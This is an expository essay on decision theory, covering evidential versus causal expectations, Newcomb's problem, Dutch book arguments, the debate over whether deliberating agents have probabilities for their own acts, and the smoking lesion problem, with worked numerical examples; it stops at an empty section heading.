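# Agents' uncertainty about their own actions: what self-knowledge does to Dutch book arguments and counterfactual reasoning

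## Two ways to evaluate an act, and what happens when the choice is already known

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among acts when it cannot be sure what each would lead to. The agent may be a person, a company or a computer program, so long as it has beliefs and preferences that numbers can represent. Most of the literature deals with uncertainty about the world outside the agent, such as whether it will rain or what a competitor will charge. But an agent can also be more or less certain about its own behaviour. A commuter who has caught the same train for ten years has little doubt about catching it tomorrow, and a program that can read its own source code may be able to work out its output before producing it. This self-knowledge causes problems for the standard ways of comparing acts and for Dutch book arguments, which philosophers use to show that some beliefs or choices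 are irrational.

An *act* is something the agent can do at will in the situation, and a *state* is a way the rest of the world might be. An act and a state together determine an *outcome*. *Utility* measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and in the money examples below, one dollar counts as one unit. The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

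The probability of an outcome can depend on which act is chosen. Suppose a student reasons that she should not study for an exam because, whether she passes or fails, she will have more fun if she doesn't study. Her reasoning fails because studying makes her more likely to pass. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns values and probabilities to this example. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, while failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. She gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Studying therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

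The phrase "a 90% chance of passing if she studies" has two readings. On one of them it is a conditional probability, which the textbooks define as a ratio:

P(S | a) = P(S and a) / P(a)

Out of all the probability that the agent gives to act a, this is the fraction that falls on cases where state S also holds. Using it as the weight gives the *evidential expectation* of the act, E(U | a): the utility the agent would expect on receiving the news that it had done a. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the theory that one should choose the act with the highest evidential expectation. The denominator P(a) is the *act probability*, the probability that the agent gives, before choosing, to its own performance of a. (The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that a deliberating agent can have such a thing.)

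On the other reading, the student asks what would happen if she were to study. The corresponding weight is P(S | do(a)), in notation from Judea Pearl's work on causal models, and the resulting average is the *counterfactual expectation*, E(U | do(a)). According to *causal decision theory* (CDT), one should choose the act with the highest counterfactual expectation. Arbital's *Causal decision theories* describes the calculation as imagining the universe as it will be at the moment of acting, changing only the physical act, and running the laws of physics forward.

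Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* illustrates the gap with a Rolex. Learning that I own one is good evidence that I am rich, since mostly rich people buy them, but buying one makes me poorer.

### Newcomb's problem

The two readings agree in the student's case, because the act there both indicates the outcome and influences it. The standard case where they disagree is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

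| | Forecast: opaque box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. The evidential expectations are then:

E(U | one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

E(U | both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

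A follower of EDT takes one box. For the counterfactual expectations, what matters is that nothing the agent does now can move money into or out of the opaque box. Let p be the agent's probability that the million is in there:

E(U | do(one box)) = 1,000,000p

E(U | do(both boxes)) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p may be, so a follower of CDT takes both.

Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers ask the agent to imagine a friend who has looked inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. She would advise taking both boxes whether or not the million is there, so the agent knows her advice without hearing it. Two-boxers also reply that the people who left with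 a thousand could not have won the million, because the opaque box was already empty when they chose.

Newcomb's problem does not specify p, the probability that the opaque box contains the million. An agent that trusts the 99% figure should set p at 0.99 times its probability of taking one box plus 0.01 times its probability of taking both. If it is evenly undecided, p is 0.5, and the counterfactual expectations are 500,000 for taking one box and 501,000 for taking both. If it is certain that it will take both, p falls to 0.01, and the expectations are 10,000 and 11,000. So the causal calculation also depends on act probabilities, but in Newcomb's problem they change both expectations by the same amount and don't affect the ranking.

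Philosophers have several ways of making the counterfactual weight precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed in a 1972 letter that P(S | do(a)) is the probability of a subjunctive conditional: if the agent were to do a, then S would hold. The supposition doesn't have to follow physical causes. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* describes a voter who wonders what would happen if she stayed at home. She has to decide whether to suppose that one vote goes missing or that everyone who reasons sufficiently like her stays at home as well. The second supposition is logical rather than causal, since it changes the result of a piece of reasoning wherever that reasoning takes place. It still yields a counterfactual expectation, though the name CDT usually refers to the causal kind.

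### What bets reveal about beliefs

The probabilities in all these formulas are degrees of belief, and the traditional way to measure a degree of belief is by the bets the believer would accept. If an agent is equally willing to buy or sell a 30-cent ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, its probability of rain tomorrow is 0.3.

Suppose an agent would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and also 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. A bookmaker sells it both. The agent has spent $1.20 and will get back exactly $1 whether or not it rains. A set of bets like this, each acceptable to the agent but together guaranteeing it a loss, is called a *Dutch book*. The agent loses because its two probabilities add up to 1.2 instead of 1. More generally, it is a theorem that anyone whose betting prices break the axioms of probability is open to a Dutch book. A converse theorem,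 which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955, shows that prices obeying the axioms are safe, given some limits on the kinds of bet.

It is less obvious what a Dutch book proves, since the agent might never meet a bookmaker or might refuse to bet. Many philosophers, drawing on Frank Ramsey's remarks, therefore treat the loss as a dramatic way of exposing a conflict among the agent's own valuations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds that the "sure loss" is a loss only if both sides place and settle the bets. This condition matters a great deal when the bets concern the agent's own acts.

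A *conditional bet* is called off, and the stakes returned, if some condition does not occur. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.4 to a football match going ahead and probability 0.3 to the match going ahead and the home side winning. A ticket pays $1 if the home side wins and is refunded if there is no match. If the agent buys the ticket for c dollars, it gains 1 − c with probability 0.3, loses c with probability 0.1 (a match but no home win), and otherwise breaks even. At the fair price, expected gains and losses balance, so 0.3(1 − c) = 0.1c and c is 0.75, or 75 cents. This equals 0.3/0.4, the conditional probability of a home win given a match. In general, the fair price of a $1 bet on X conditional on b is P(X and b)/P(b).

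The agent can also build this bet from two ordinary ones. It buys one ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if the match goes ahead and the home side wins. It buys another for 45 cents that pays 75 cents if there is no match, which is a fair price because the probability of no match is 0.6. The tickets cost 75 cents in total. If there is no match, the agent gets that 75 cents back, and if there is one, it holds a ticket that pays $1 if the home side wins.

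A bookmaker can use this construction against an agent that misprices the conditional bet at 60 cents rather than 75. The bookmaker buys the conditional ticket from the agent for 60 cents and sells the agent the two ordinary tickets for a total of 75. If the match goes ahead, the payments on a home win cancel and the agent loses 15 cents. If there is no match, neither side gains or loses, so this is not yet a Dutch book. To guarantee a loss, the bookmaker sells the agent another ticket that pays 15 cents if the match goes ahead, at the fair price of 6 cents. The agent then loses 6 cents whether or not the match goes ahead.

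Those 6 cents are the pricing error, 15 cents, multiplied by the probability of the match, 0.4. The guaranteed loss shrinks in proportion to that probability and is zero when the probability is zero.

### An act the agent knows it will not take

An agent facing Newcomb's problem has thought it through, knows how it makes decisions, and is certain that it will take both boxes. Its probability of taking one box is therefore 0. To calculate the evidential expectation of taking one box, the agent needs the probability that the million is there given that it takes one box. The ratio formula gives 0/0 for this probability, which is undefined.

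Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, calls this the zero denominator problem, and it is a serious defect in a decision theory. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, points out that an agent choosing between acts needs a conditional probability for every state given every act open to it, and here those probabilities are undefined for one of the two acts. The 990,000 in the earlier calculation relied on a figure of 99% given in the story, which the agent's own unconditional probabilities no longer determine. The problem arises from ordinary updating. Just as an agent that learns a die has landed odd gives probability 0 to its having landed even, an agent that learns what it is going to do gives probability 0 to everything else it could have done.

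Bets cannot settle what probability the agent should give to the million being there if it takes one box. The agent knows it will take both boxes, so it knows that any bet conditional on taking one will be called off. Whether it prices such a bet at 99 cents or at 1 cent, no bookmaker can make it lose money for choosing the wrong price.

The counterfactual expectation E(U | do(one box)) is still defined for an agent that is certain to take both boxes. It is 10,000, and computing it doesn't require dividing by the probability of taking one box. Some formulations of CDT do require that division. Brian Skyrms's version averages over the factors outside the agent's influence, but within that average it uses ordinary probabilities conditional on the act for anything the act may influence. If the act has probability zero, these conditional probabilities are undefined, unless the factors outside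 the agent's influence already determine the result, as they do in Newcomb's problem.

Having a value is not the same as having the right one. Imagine an agent that is certain to take both boxes and also believes, for no reason, that if it took the opaque box alone the money would burst into flames. It will never take the opaque box alone. It will never lose a bet conditional on doing so, and it will never see its belief fail. (There is a further doubt about whether such bets could correct the belief even if they did come to settlement, since a conditional bet measures P(X | b), and P(X | do(b)) may be a different number.)

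Supposing something that an agent is already certain of should change nothing, so if P(a) = 1, then P(X | do(a)) should equal P(X). Conditioning meets this requirement because the denominator, P(a), is 1. Imaging, a common formal model of counterfactual supposition, moves the probability of each world where the agent does not do a to nearby worlds where it does. It also meets the requirement, because when the agent is certain of a, there is no probability to move. In the Newcomb example, if the agent is certain to take both boxes, the evidential and counterfactual expectations of taking both are each 11,000. Any remaining difference between EDT and CDT concerns taking one box, which the agent is certain not to do.

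One response to the missing value is to change the mathematics, and Hájek argues for treating conditional probability as basic and deriving unconditional probability from it. His best examples are persuasive. The probability that a die landed even, given that it landed even, is surely 1, even for someone who is certain that it landed odd. If a point is chosen at random on a perfect sphere, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere, given that it lies on the equator, is surely 1/2, although the equator has no area and therefore has probability zero. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi, among others, worked out axioms that allow conditional probabilities to be defined in such cases.

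For an agent choosing between acts, however, this supplies a number without a reason for it. The usual link between the two kinds of probability is P(X and b) = P(X | b) × P(b). When P(b) is zero, both sides are zero whatever P(X | b) is. If the earlier agent, which is certain to take both boxes, has a primitive probability r of finding the million given that it takes one, its evidential expectation is 1,000,000r for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. It should therefore take one box if r is 0.99 and both if r is 0.005. Both values satisfy the axioms and fit everything the agent believes about what will actually happen. In Hájek's examples, logic or symmetry determines the answer, but an agent considering an act it will not take often has neither to rely on.

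Taking limits does not solve this problem. One could replace the equator with a thin strip around it, compute the ratio, and let the strip shrink. But Hájek notes that strips that are wider in the west than in the east also shrink to the equator, and they give answers above 1/2. The same problem arises for an act whose probability approaches zero, because the result can depend on the circumstances in which the agent would still have taken it.

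That leaves two remedies that go beyond the axioms. One is to keep every act probability above zero, if necessary by *forced exploration*, a rule that makes the agent take each act with at least some small probability, epsilon, so that it sometimes does what it would rather not. Every ratio then has a value, and every conditional bet has some chance of being settled. Several philosophers have defended the general principle that a rational agent gives probability zero only to contradictions. Hájek objects that ordinary learning violates this principle. Another drawback is that an agent that studies itself can never be completely certain what it will do, however well it understands its own workings.

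The other remedy is to find counterfactuals that do not depend on act probabilities and that stay sound when the agent knows its choice. Causal counterfactuals are a candidate for a person facing two boxes, because the person's choice does not change what the boxes contain. Suitable counterfactuals are harder to find for a program that can prove from its own source code which act it will output. Supposing that it outputs a different act means supposing that a theorem is false, and the laws of physics do not determine what should then stay fixed.

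## Betting on one's own choice

Evidential and causal decision theorists both use probabilities for an agent's own acts, but some philosophers deny that an agent can have such probabilities while still choosing. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. A waiter can estimate how likely a diner is to order the fish, but the diner has to decide whether to order it, and an estimate of what she will decide seems irrelevant to her choice.

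Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates two versions of the view. The weak thesis is that an agent never gives probability zero or one to any of the options it is choosing among, and the strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all. The weak thesis has had many supporters, while the main defenders of the strong one are Levi and Wolfgang Spohn. Even the strong thesis applies only to the agent's current choice. Levi allows the diner to predict what she will order next week, and other people to predict what she will order tonight. He also allows her to have conditional probabilities, such as the probability of indigestion given that she orders the fish.

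However, the strong thesis also rules out probabilities for events other than the agent's own actions. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq while believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any probability he gave to her worrying would also be his probability of going to Iraq. So if he cannot have a probability for going, he cannot have one for her worrying either.

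### A ticket that changes the choice

Spohn argued for the strong thesis in 1977 by considering bets. Suppose an agent can do A, which is worth $10 to her, or B, which is worth $8. While she is choosing, someone offers her a ticket that costs C dollars and pays S dollars if she does B. She ends up with $10 if she refuses the ticket and does A, and with 8 + S − C dollars if she buys it and does B. Buying the ticket and doing B is therefore better whenever C is less than S − 2.

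| Ticket pays, if she does B | Highest price she would pay | Price divided by stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0 | 0 |
| $5 | $3 | 0.6 |
| $10 | $8 | 0.8 |
| $100 | $98 | 0.98 |

For a ticket on rain, the ratio of price to stake, called the *betting rate*, would be the same whatever the stake. A bet can measure a belief because this rate is constant. For tickets on B, the ratio rises from 0 towards 1 as the stake grows, so no single betting rate expresses her credence in B. At any given stake, the price depends only on the $2 by which she prefers A.

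She would also sell someone a $10 ticket on B for a few cents, since she could then do A, keep the money and owe nothing. She would buy this ticket at any price below $8 and sell it at any price above zero, so no single price stands out as the fair one.

Spohn concluded that an agent's readiness to bet on her own act depends on how much she would gain, not on the odds. If doing B instead of A would lose her $2, she would pay $10 for a ticket that pays $15 if she does B, because the $5 gain is more than the $2 loss. She would refuse to pay $2 for a ticket that pays $3 if she does B, even though the odds are the same, because the $1 gain is less than the $2 loss. If a probability is a betting rate, she has no probability for B.

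Rabinowicz objects that this calculation assumes she is certain to do B once she has bought the ticket, although buying a ticket on B is not the same as deciding to do B. Say she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will buy a $10 ticket and then do A anyway. Buying is then worth 0.9 × (18 − C) + 0.1 × (10 − C) = 17.2 − C, so she should pay at most $7.20 instead of $8. She could rule out such doubts only if she were certain of her own rationality. But an agent that is certain of its rationality, and can work out which acts are rational, is also certain that it will not do the others. The weak thesis excludes that certainty, and Spohn cannot have meant to deny the weak thesis in order to prove the strong one.

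Rabinowicz then repairs the argument himself. In his version, the agent thinks it only likely that she would do B after buying the ticket. If nobody offers her a ticket, she thinks B improbable. Once somebody offers one at a good price, she expects to buy it and do B, so the offer raises the very probability it was meant to measure. But a betting rate is a disposition to accept bets if they are offered, and it cannot depend on whether anyone offers them.

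In this form, the argument also implies that she could have no probability for what she will do next Tuesday, since a ticket on that act would give her a reason to do it. Levi would not accept this. We can avoid the implication by imagining that she forgets the ticket as soon as she buys it and learns of it again only after she has acted. A forgotten ticket cannot influence her on Tuesday, so the price she would pay for it does reflect how likely she thinks the act is. This does not work for the choice she is making now, because if she decides about the ticket and the act at the same moment, she has no time to forget.

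Rabinowicz concedes that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for her options, but not that she has no probabilities for them. He thinks the example shows that an agent can have a probability without a corresponding betting rate, and Hájek agrees. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. With a ticket that paid a million dollars if he fell asleep, he would be much less confident, because he can picture himself still awake at 5 a.m. But nobody would infer that he has no opinion now about whether he will sleep. In a 2002 reply to Levi, which Liu and Price (2019) discuss in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, the philosopher James Joyce similarly granted that ordinary wagers cannot elicit an agent's probabilities for her own acts, but took this to show only that those probabilities are hard to measure.

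Rabinowicz proposes a bet that could measure an agent's probabilities for her own choices. The agent promises to trade a ticket on B at a stated price, and the other party will decide whether she buys or sells. She has no idea which, so the promise gives her no reason to favour or avoid B. Suppose the ticket pays $10 if she chooses B and is priced at $3. If her probability for B is 0.3, she expects to break even whether she buys or sells. If it is 0.5, she expects to gain $2 by buying and lose $2 by selling. A cautious agent, who judges a deal by the worse of its two expectations, will refuse, so she will accept only a price that matches her probability.

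The proposal is ingenious but fragile, because the agent has a motive to do B as soon as she suspects that she will have to buy. Rabinowicz admits that the complete uncertainty it requires is very rare, and that under other rules for choice, including Levi's own, she would refuse the promise even at the matching price. Still, the proposal describes a possible link between act probabilities and betting, which Spohn's argument seemed to rule out.

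### Levi on options one is certain not to take

Levi argues for the strong thesis differently. He starts from the claim that an act is not an option in an agent's deliberation if she is certain she will not do it, even if she is physically able to do it and thinks it would be best.

He combines this with a betting argument about the act the agent prefers. Suppose the ticket pays S if she does A. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, treats the offer as doubling the number of her options, since she can now do either act with or without the ticket:

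| | With the ticket | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Do A | 10 + S − C | 10 |
| Do B | 8 − C | 8 |

If the ticket costs no more than the stake, buying it and doing A is at least as good as any alternative. She would therefore pay up to $10 for a $10 ticket on A, so her betting rate for A is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will do A. B is then no longer an option, by Levi's starting claim.

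The argument doesn't depend on the details of A and B. In every choice, the options left to an agent would be exactly those her principles of choice allow, which Levi calls *admissible*, so the principles would never rule anything out. Levi thinks that principles of choice should rule something out at least sometimes, and he therefore gives up the assumption that an agent has probabilities for her options. He says that an agent who assigns such probabilities is not inconsistent, but that if she uses them to calculate expected utilities, her principles will rule nothing out.

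Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do two things together does not imply being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow lorry is happy to change lanes and accelerate, but if he is unsure whether he would change lanes, he should not accelerate. Similarly, the agent is happy to buy the ticket and do A, but if she has any doubt about doing A, she should not pay $10 for a ticket that can return at most $10. Rabinowicz says a betting rate should depend on which bets she would take on their own.

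Levi answers that his scenario leaves no room for such a doubt. Buying the ticket and doing A is one of her options, and regarding something as an option means being certain that one will do it if one chooses it. If she is considering the ticket on its own, she is at that moment a spectator rather than someone deciding between A and B, and Levi agrees that a spectator can have probabilities.

Levi's answer is right about the case he describes, but it also weakens the inference from the agent's betting rate to her beliefs. If she decides about the ticket and the act together, her willingness to pay the full stake shows that she prefers A. Levi and Rabinowicz agree that an agent's betting rate during deliberation doesn't reveal a degree of belief. They disagree about whether she still has a degree of belief when the betting rate doesn't measure it, and facts about prices can't settle that.

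The figure of 1 is also open to doubt, because her buying and selling prices agree only for stakes of $2 or less. She would pay up to $10 for a $10 ticket on A, but she would also sell one for $2.01, do B, and finish with $10.01. Ties cause more trouble. Suppose A and B are both worth $10 and she may take a ticket on either one but not both. Levi's method implies that she should be willing to pay the full stake for either ticket, which would give each act probability 1. Levi replies, correctly, that no rational agent would pay the full stake for both tickets, but Rabinowicz's version of the case doesn't allow her to buy both.

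Hájek raises several other objections to the argument from vacuity. A rational agent, he says, need not be certain that she is rational, since her evidence about herself is never that good. Even if she is certain that she will choose rationally, she may not yet have worked out which act is rational, and until she has, she can't rule out the inferior options. If Levi has in mind an ideal agent who sees the answer at once, that agent has no need to deliberate, so rationality would crowd out deliberation for her. Hájek adds that a diner who is certain to order the red wine is still able to order the white.

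This last objection bears on the zero denominator problem. If Levi is right, an agent that is certain it will take both boxes does not have the option of taking one, so it does not need the missing evidential expectation for that act. But if our agent became certain, for no good reason, that she would not do A, Levi's rule would leave her with only B, and no principle of choice could criticise her for passing up $2. Rabinowicz mentions a safer condition, under which an act stops being an option only if the agent believes she would not do it even after considering it seriously. An unfounded certainty would not meet this condition, although the condition brings back the question of what she would do if she considered the act.

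### Whether act probabilities have any use

Spohn also argued, more simply, that an agent does the act she likes best, however probable it is. Since the act's probability makes no difference to her choice, there is no reason to suppose that she assigns the act a probability. Rabinowicz reports that Spohn regards this argument as the source of the thesis's intuitive appeal. Levi agrees with Spohn and calls any such probabilities "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

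If an agent's probabilities for her own choices are useless to her, that is a weak reason to deny that she has them. An hour before dinner, our diner might have had good evidence that she would order the fish, and a probability based on it. When she opens the menu, she still has the evidence and remembers the probability she drew from it. Rabinowicz asks why she should give up the probability if it does no harm. Hájek borrows a comparison from Edward Elliott. People have preferences about whether it rains, even though in Leonard Savage's classic decision theory these preferences make no difference to a choice, since the rain doesn't depend on it.

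Act probabilities may still be useful. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent can save time by giving less thought to options she is unlikely to choose. He also points out that in some problems each step towards an act gives the agent a reason to avoid it, and that these shifts are hard to describe without probabilities for the acts. Spohn replied, in private correspondence, that such suggestions belong to a theory of how people deliberate, and that decision theory is not such a theory.

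Evidential decision theory seems to need act probabilities for a more basic reason, which is that the ratio formula for conditional probability has P(a) in the denominator. Spohn avoids this by letting the agent have probabilities conditional on an act without having a probability for the act itself. Rabinowicz thinks this works as long as the agent doesn't have too many conditional probabilities, since a full enough set of them determines the act probabilities too.

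Newcomb's problem shows how this can happen. Let x be the agent's probability that she takes one box and y her probability that the predictor forecast it. If she believes that the forecast is right 99% of the time whichever choice she makes, then y = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x). If she also believes that her choice matches the forecast 99% of the time whichever forecast the predictor made, then x = 0.99y + 0.01(1 − y). The only solution is x = y = 0.5, so holding both beliefs commits her to a probability of 0.5 that she takes one box.

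Levi takes such results to show that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. On his account, descriptions of the problem give the probability of the agent's act given the forecast, whereas evidential decision theory needs the probability of the forecast given her act. Converting one to the other requires a probability for the forecast, which then determines a probability for the act. But one can state the problem using the predictor's accuracy given each act, as in the first equation, and the evidential calculation needs no other probabilities. The agent can then evaluate both acts without any opinion about x.

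Causal decision theory is harder to separate from act probabilities, even though these probabilities don't affect how it ranks the acts in Newcomb's problem. As Hájek notes, an agent who has no probabilities for her acts, but believes they are correlated with background facts, has none for those facts either. She therefore can't compute a counterfactual expectation in any problem where the ranking of acts depends on those facts. Levi accepts this consequence and rejects causal decision theory, at least where its advice differs from Savage's. He also rejects Richard Jeffrey's original evidential theory, which assigns a probability to every proposition, including those about the agent's own acts.

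Robert Aumann's game-theoretic account of correlated equilibrium also gives agents probabilities for their own acts, because the players share a probability distribution over every combination of their acts. Hájek counts this as evidence against the crowding-out thesis. Levi accepts the thesis and therefore doubts Aumann's result. Both inferences are valid, so such examples will persuade only someone who already trusts the theory they come from.

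### Evidence about what one is going to do

Many philosophers who find the thesis attractive are thinking more about freedom than about bets. Huw Price once argued that, from the agent's own point of view, there is no evidence about how she will choose. Hájek replies that she usually has more evidence than anyone else. Like her friends, she knows how she has chosen before, but she can also notice an inclination towards the red wine that nobody else can see. Jennie Louise considered a different argument, that to predict one's own act is to treat oneself as an object moved by outside forces. Hájek points out that people predict their friends' choices all the time without doubting that their friends are free.

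In *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply to Hájek, Vavova thinks that his examples about wine are easy cases for his view. She borrows a harder one from Berislav Marušić. One runner is thinking of entering a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. A second runner is fitter, and her only obstacle is a lottery for places, which she has a 30% chance of winning. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. But Vavova argues that the first runner would be wrong to think about her 30% as the second thinks about hers, because she would be treating something that is up to her as if it were not. The first runner should still use the figure, for instance to decide that she needs a training partner.

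In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler illustrate the tension with a runner who has an 80% chance of following through on a decision to run a marathon. If she decides to run and also accepts the odds, she is committed to saying both that she will run and that there is a 20% chance she won't. On their view, she should use evidence about how hard the race is to decide whether to take it on and how to prepare, but not to predict whether she will run. These examples concern acts spread over months, which Levi allows an agent to predict, so they don't support his thesis as he states it. But they suggest that an agent could have a probability for her own act and still be wrong to treat it like any other probability.

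Joyce's view is almost the opposite of Levi's. He argues that an agent can't regard an act as under her control unless she believes that deciding on it would make her do it. He says she must also have beliefs about what she will decide if we are to explain how she reaches a deliberate decision. These beliefs are unusual because they are self-fulfilling. If she becomes confident that she will decide on A, her confidence helps to make it true, so her evidence allows her to believe either that she will do A or that she won't. Joyce nevertheless thinks it is always a fallacy to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it. He also calls act probabilities "a kind of epiphenomena in decision theory", which is nearly Levi's phrase.

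Liu and Price argue that the similarity is no accident and that much of the dispute is about what a few words mean. They start from Frank Ramsey's definition of a degree of belief in terms of the gambles an agent would choose. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to accept a gamble, and a second gamble pays her depending on whether she accepts the first. The second gamble adds a fixed reward to one of her choices, just as the ticket on B did. Her response therefore reveals what she prefers, but not how likely she thinks her choice is. If "credence" is used in Ramsey's sense, deliberation does crowd out credences about the act.

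Whether someone has act probabilities while deliberating can depend on what counts as the agent. Liu and Price imagine a man with a digital assistant in his pocket that constantly estimates what he will do next. If the man and the assistant together count as one agent, that agent has act probabilities while deliberating. Joyce differs from Ramsey more subtly. He treats an intention as partly a belief about what one will do, whereas Ramsey keeps intentions and beliefs apart. Both think that a deliberating agent may set aside the ordinary evidence about how she is likely to act. When Levi denies that she can predict her act, he means that she can't predict it from that evidence, and Joyce doesn't claim that she should.

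"Deliberation" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either the moment of revising one's view about what to do or a process that takes all afternoon. In Liu and Price's *Heart of DARCness* (2019), a detective called Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She found new evidence at lunch and is now pacing the garden, considering it. It would be misleading to report her confidence as 75%, and she hasn't arrived at a new figure. A gap of this kind is to be expected at the moment of revision, but during the longer process an agent can have a provisional probability at each pause. This answers Hájek's complaint that probabilities would have to vanish when an agent starts to deliberate and reappear when she stops.

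Liu and Price think that the gap also has a deeper source. If someone asks me whether I believe it is raining, I look out of the window rather than examine my own mind for evidence of the belief. Following Richard Moran, they argue that a person who is deciding answers the question "What am I going to do?" in the same way, by considering what is worth doing. Their diagnosis accounts well for the dispute between Levi and Joyce. It is less effective against Hájek, who can accept that a diner makes up her mind by thinking about wine and still hold that, while deciding, she considers herself more likely to choose the red than a glass of petrol.

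### Dutch books that need a price for an act

A bookmaker who bets with an agent about her own choice can guarantee her a loss even if nothing is wrong with her beliefs. Suppose she gets $10 for doing A and $8 for doing B, and a ticket pays $10 if she does B. If she is offered the ticket for $7.90, she should buy it and do B, which leaves her with $10.10. If she is instead asked to sell such a ticket for 10 cents, she should agree and do A, which also leaves her with $10.10. Each deal is acceptable to her on its own, but if she made both, the ticket payments would cancel and she would lose $7.80 on the bets whatever she did.

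She would never knowingly make both deals. Once she has bought the ticket for $7.90, doing B will bring her another $10, and she will not sell that prospect for 10 cents. Dutch book arguments usually assume that bets acceptable one at a time are acceptable together. This assumption is harmless for small bets on the weather, but it fails for bets on her own act because each bet changes what she has reason to do, so the loss doesn't expose a conflict in her beliefs.

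The difficulty extends to conditional bets. In the football example, the bookmaker could guarantee the agent a loss only by also selling her a fairly priced ticket on the match going ahead. If the condition is one of her own acts, the bookmaker needs a fair price for a ticket on that act. According to Spohn and Levi, there is no such price while she is choosing, so the bookmaker can't set up the Dutch book. A bookmaker could still trade with her beforehand, when Levi allows her to have probabilities for the coming choice. But unless she forgets the tickets, she will still hold them when she chooses, and they will be among her reasons.

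Rabinowicz, Joyce and Hájek think that the agent has a probability for her own act, and that a bookmaker could in principle calculate with it, but they reject the assumption that she must be willing to trade at the corresponding price. A Dutch book that includes a bet on her act might still illustrate an inconsistency in her opinions, as Ramsey's followers interpret such books, but her actual betting need not lead to the loss. On Liu and Price's analysis, anyone who uses such an argument would have to say what the price measures. The assistant in the agent's pocket can set a legitimate price, but a loss on bets at that price is evidence about the assistant's forecasts.

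The obvious repair is to keep the bets small. Our agent prefers A by $2, so no ticket on B with a stake below $2 can change her choice. In a Dutch book argument about causal decision theory, the researcher Abram Demski assumes that small bets leave act probabilities unchanged. How small the bets must be depends on the gap in value between the options. If B were worth $9.99, a ticket paying two cents could be enough to change her choice.

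An agent who clearly prefers A, and knows it, has little doubt that she will do A. Her probability for B is close to zero, and so is the loss that a bookmaker can guarantee by exploiting a mistake in her bets conditional on B. Small bets work best against an agent who is uncertain what she will do for some reason other than a close contest between her options. Forced exploration would produce such an agent, because a rule that makes her do B one time in a hundred applies whether or not she has bet on B.

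## The smoking lesion: when self-knowledge removes the evidence in an act

An agent's knowledge of its own choice helps in the *smoking lesion* problem, though so far it has mostly caused trouble by leaving expectations undefined and spoiling bets. Philosophers use the problem as an objection to EDT. In it, smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that causes both cancer and an urge to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often than other people. A woman who knows all this and would enjoy smoking is deciding whether to smoke.

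Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion. The urge has probability 0.9 in people with the lesion and 0.1 in people without it. People smoke with probability 0.8 if they have the urge and 0.1 if they don't. A typical group of 1,000 people then looks like this:

| | Smoke | Do not smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion and urge | 144 | 36 |
| Lesion, no urge | 2 | 18 |
| Urge, no lesion | 64 | 16 |
| Neither | 72 | 648 |

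Of the 282 smokers, 146 have the lesion, so P(lesion | smoke) is about 0.52. Of the 718 non-smokers, 54 have it, so P(lesion | not smoke) is about 0.08. Let smoking be worth 1 and cancer −100, and suppose that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. If the woman has no idea whether she has the urge, her expectations (from the unrounded probabilities) are:

E(U | smoke) = 1 − 51.8 = −50.8

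E(U | not smoke) = −7.5

E(U | do(smoke)) = 1 − 20 = −19

E(U | do(not smoke)) = −20

A follower of EDT gives up cigarettes and a follower of CDT smokes. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, uses a gene instead of a lesion and calls the advice to abstain irrational. Defenders of EDT tend to agree that the agent should smoke, and they try to show that EDT, properly applied, recommends it.

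Now suppose that she notices the urge. Of the 260 people who have it, 208 smoke, and 144 of those have the lesion. The other 52 don't smoke, and 36 of those have the lesion. Both fractions are about 0.69, so the probability of the lesion no longer depends on what she does:

E(U | smoke, urge) = 1 − 69.2 = −68.2

E(U | not smoke, urge) = −69.2

Given the urge, the counterfactual expectations are also −68.2 and −69.2. Noticing the urge made it more probable that she has the lesion, but her choice doesn't change that probability any further. The lesion affects smoking only through the urge, so anyone who knows about the urge has already learned everything the act could reveal about the lesion. Statisticians say that the urge *screens off* the act from the lesion.

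### Noticing the urge, and supposing that one has decided

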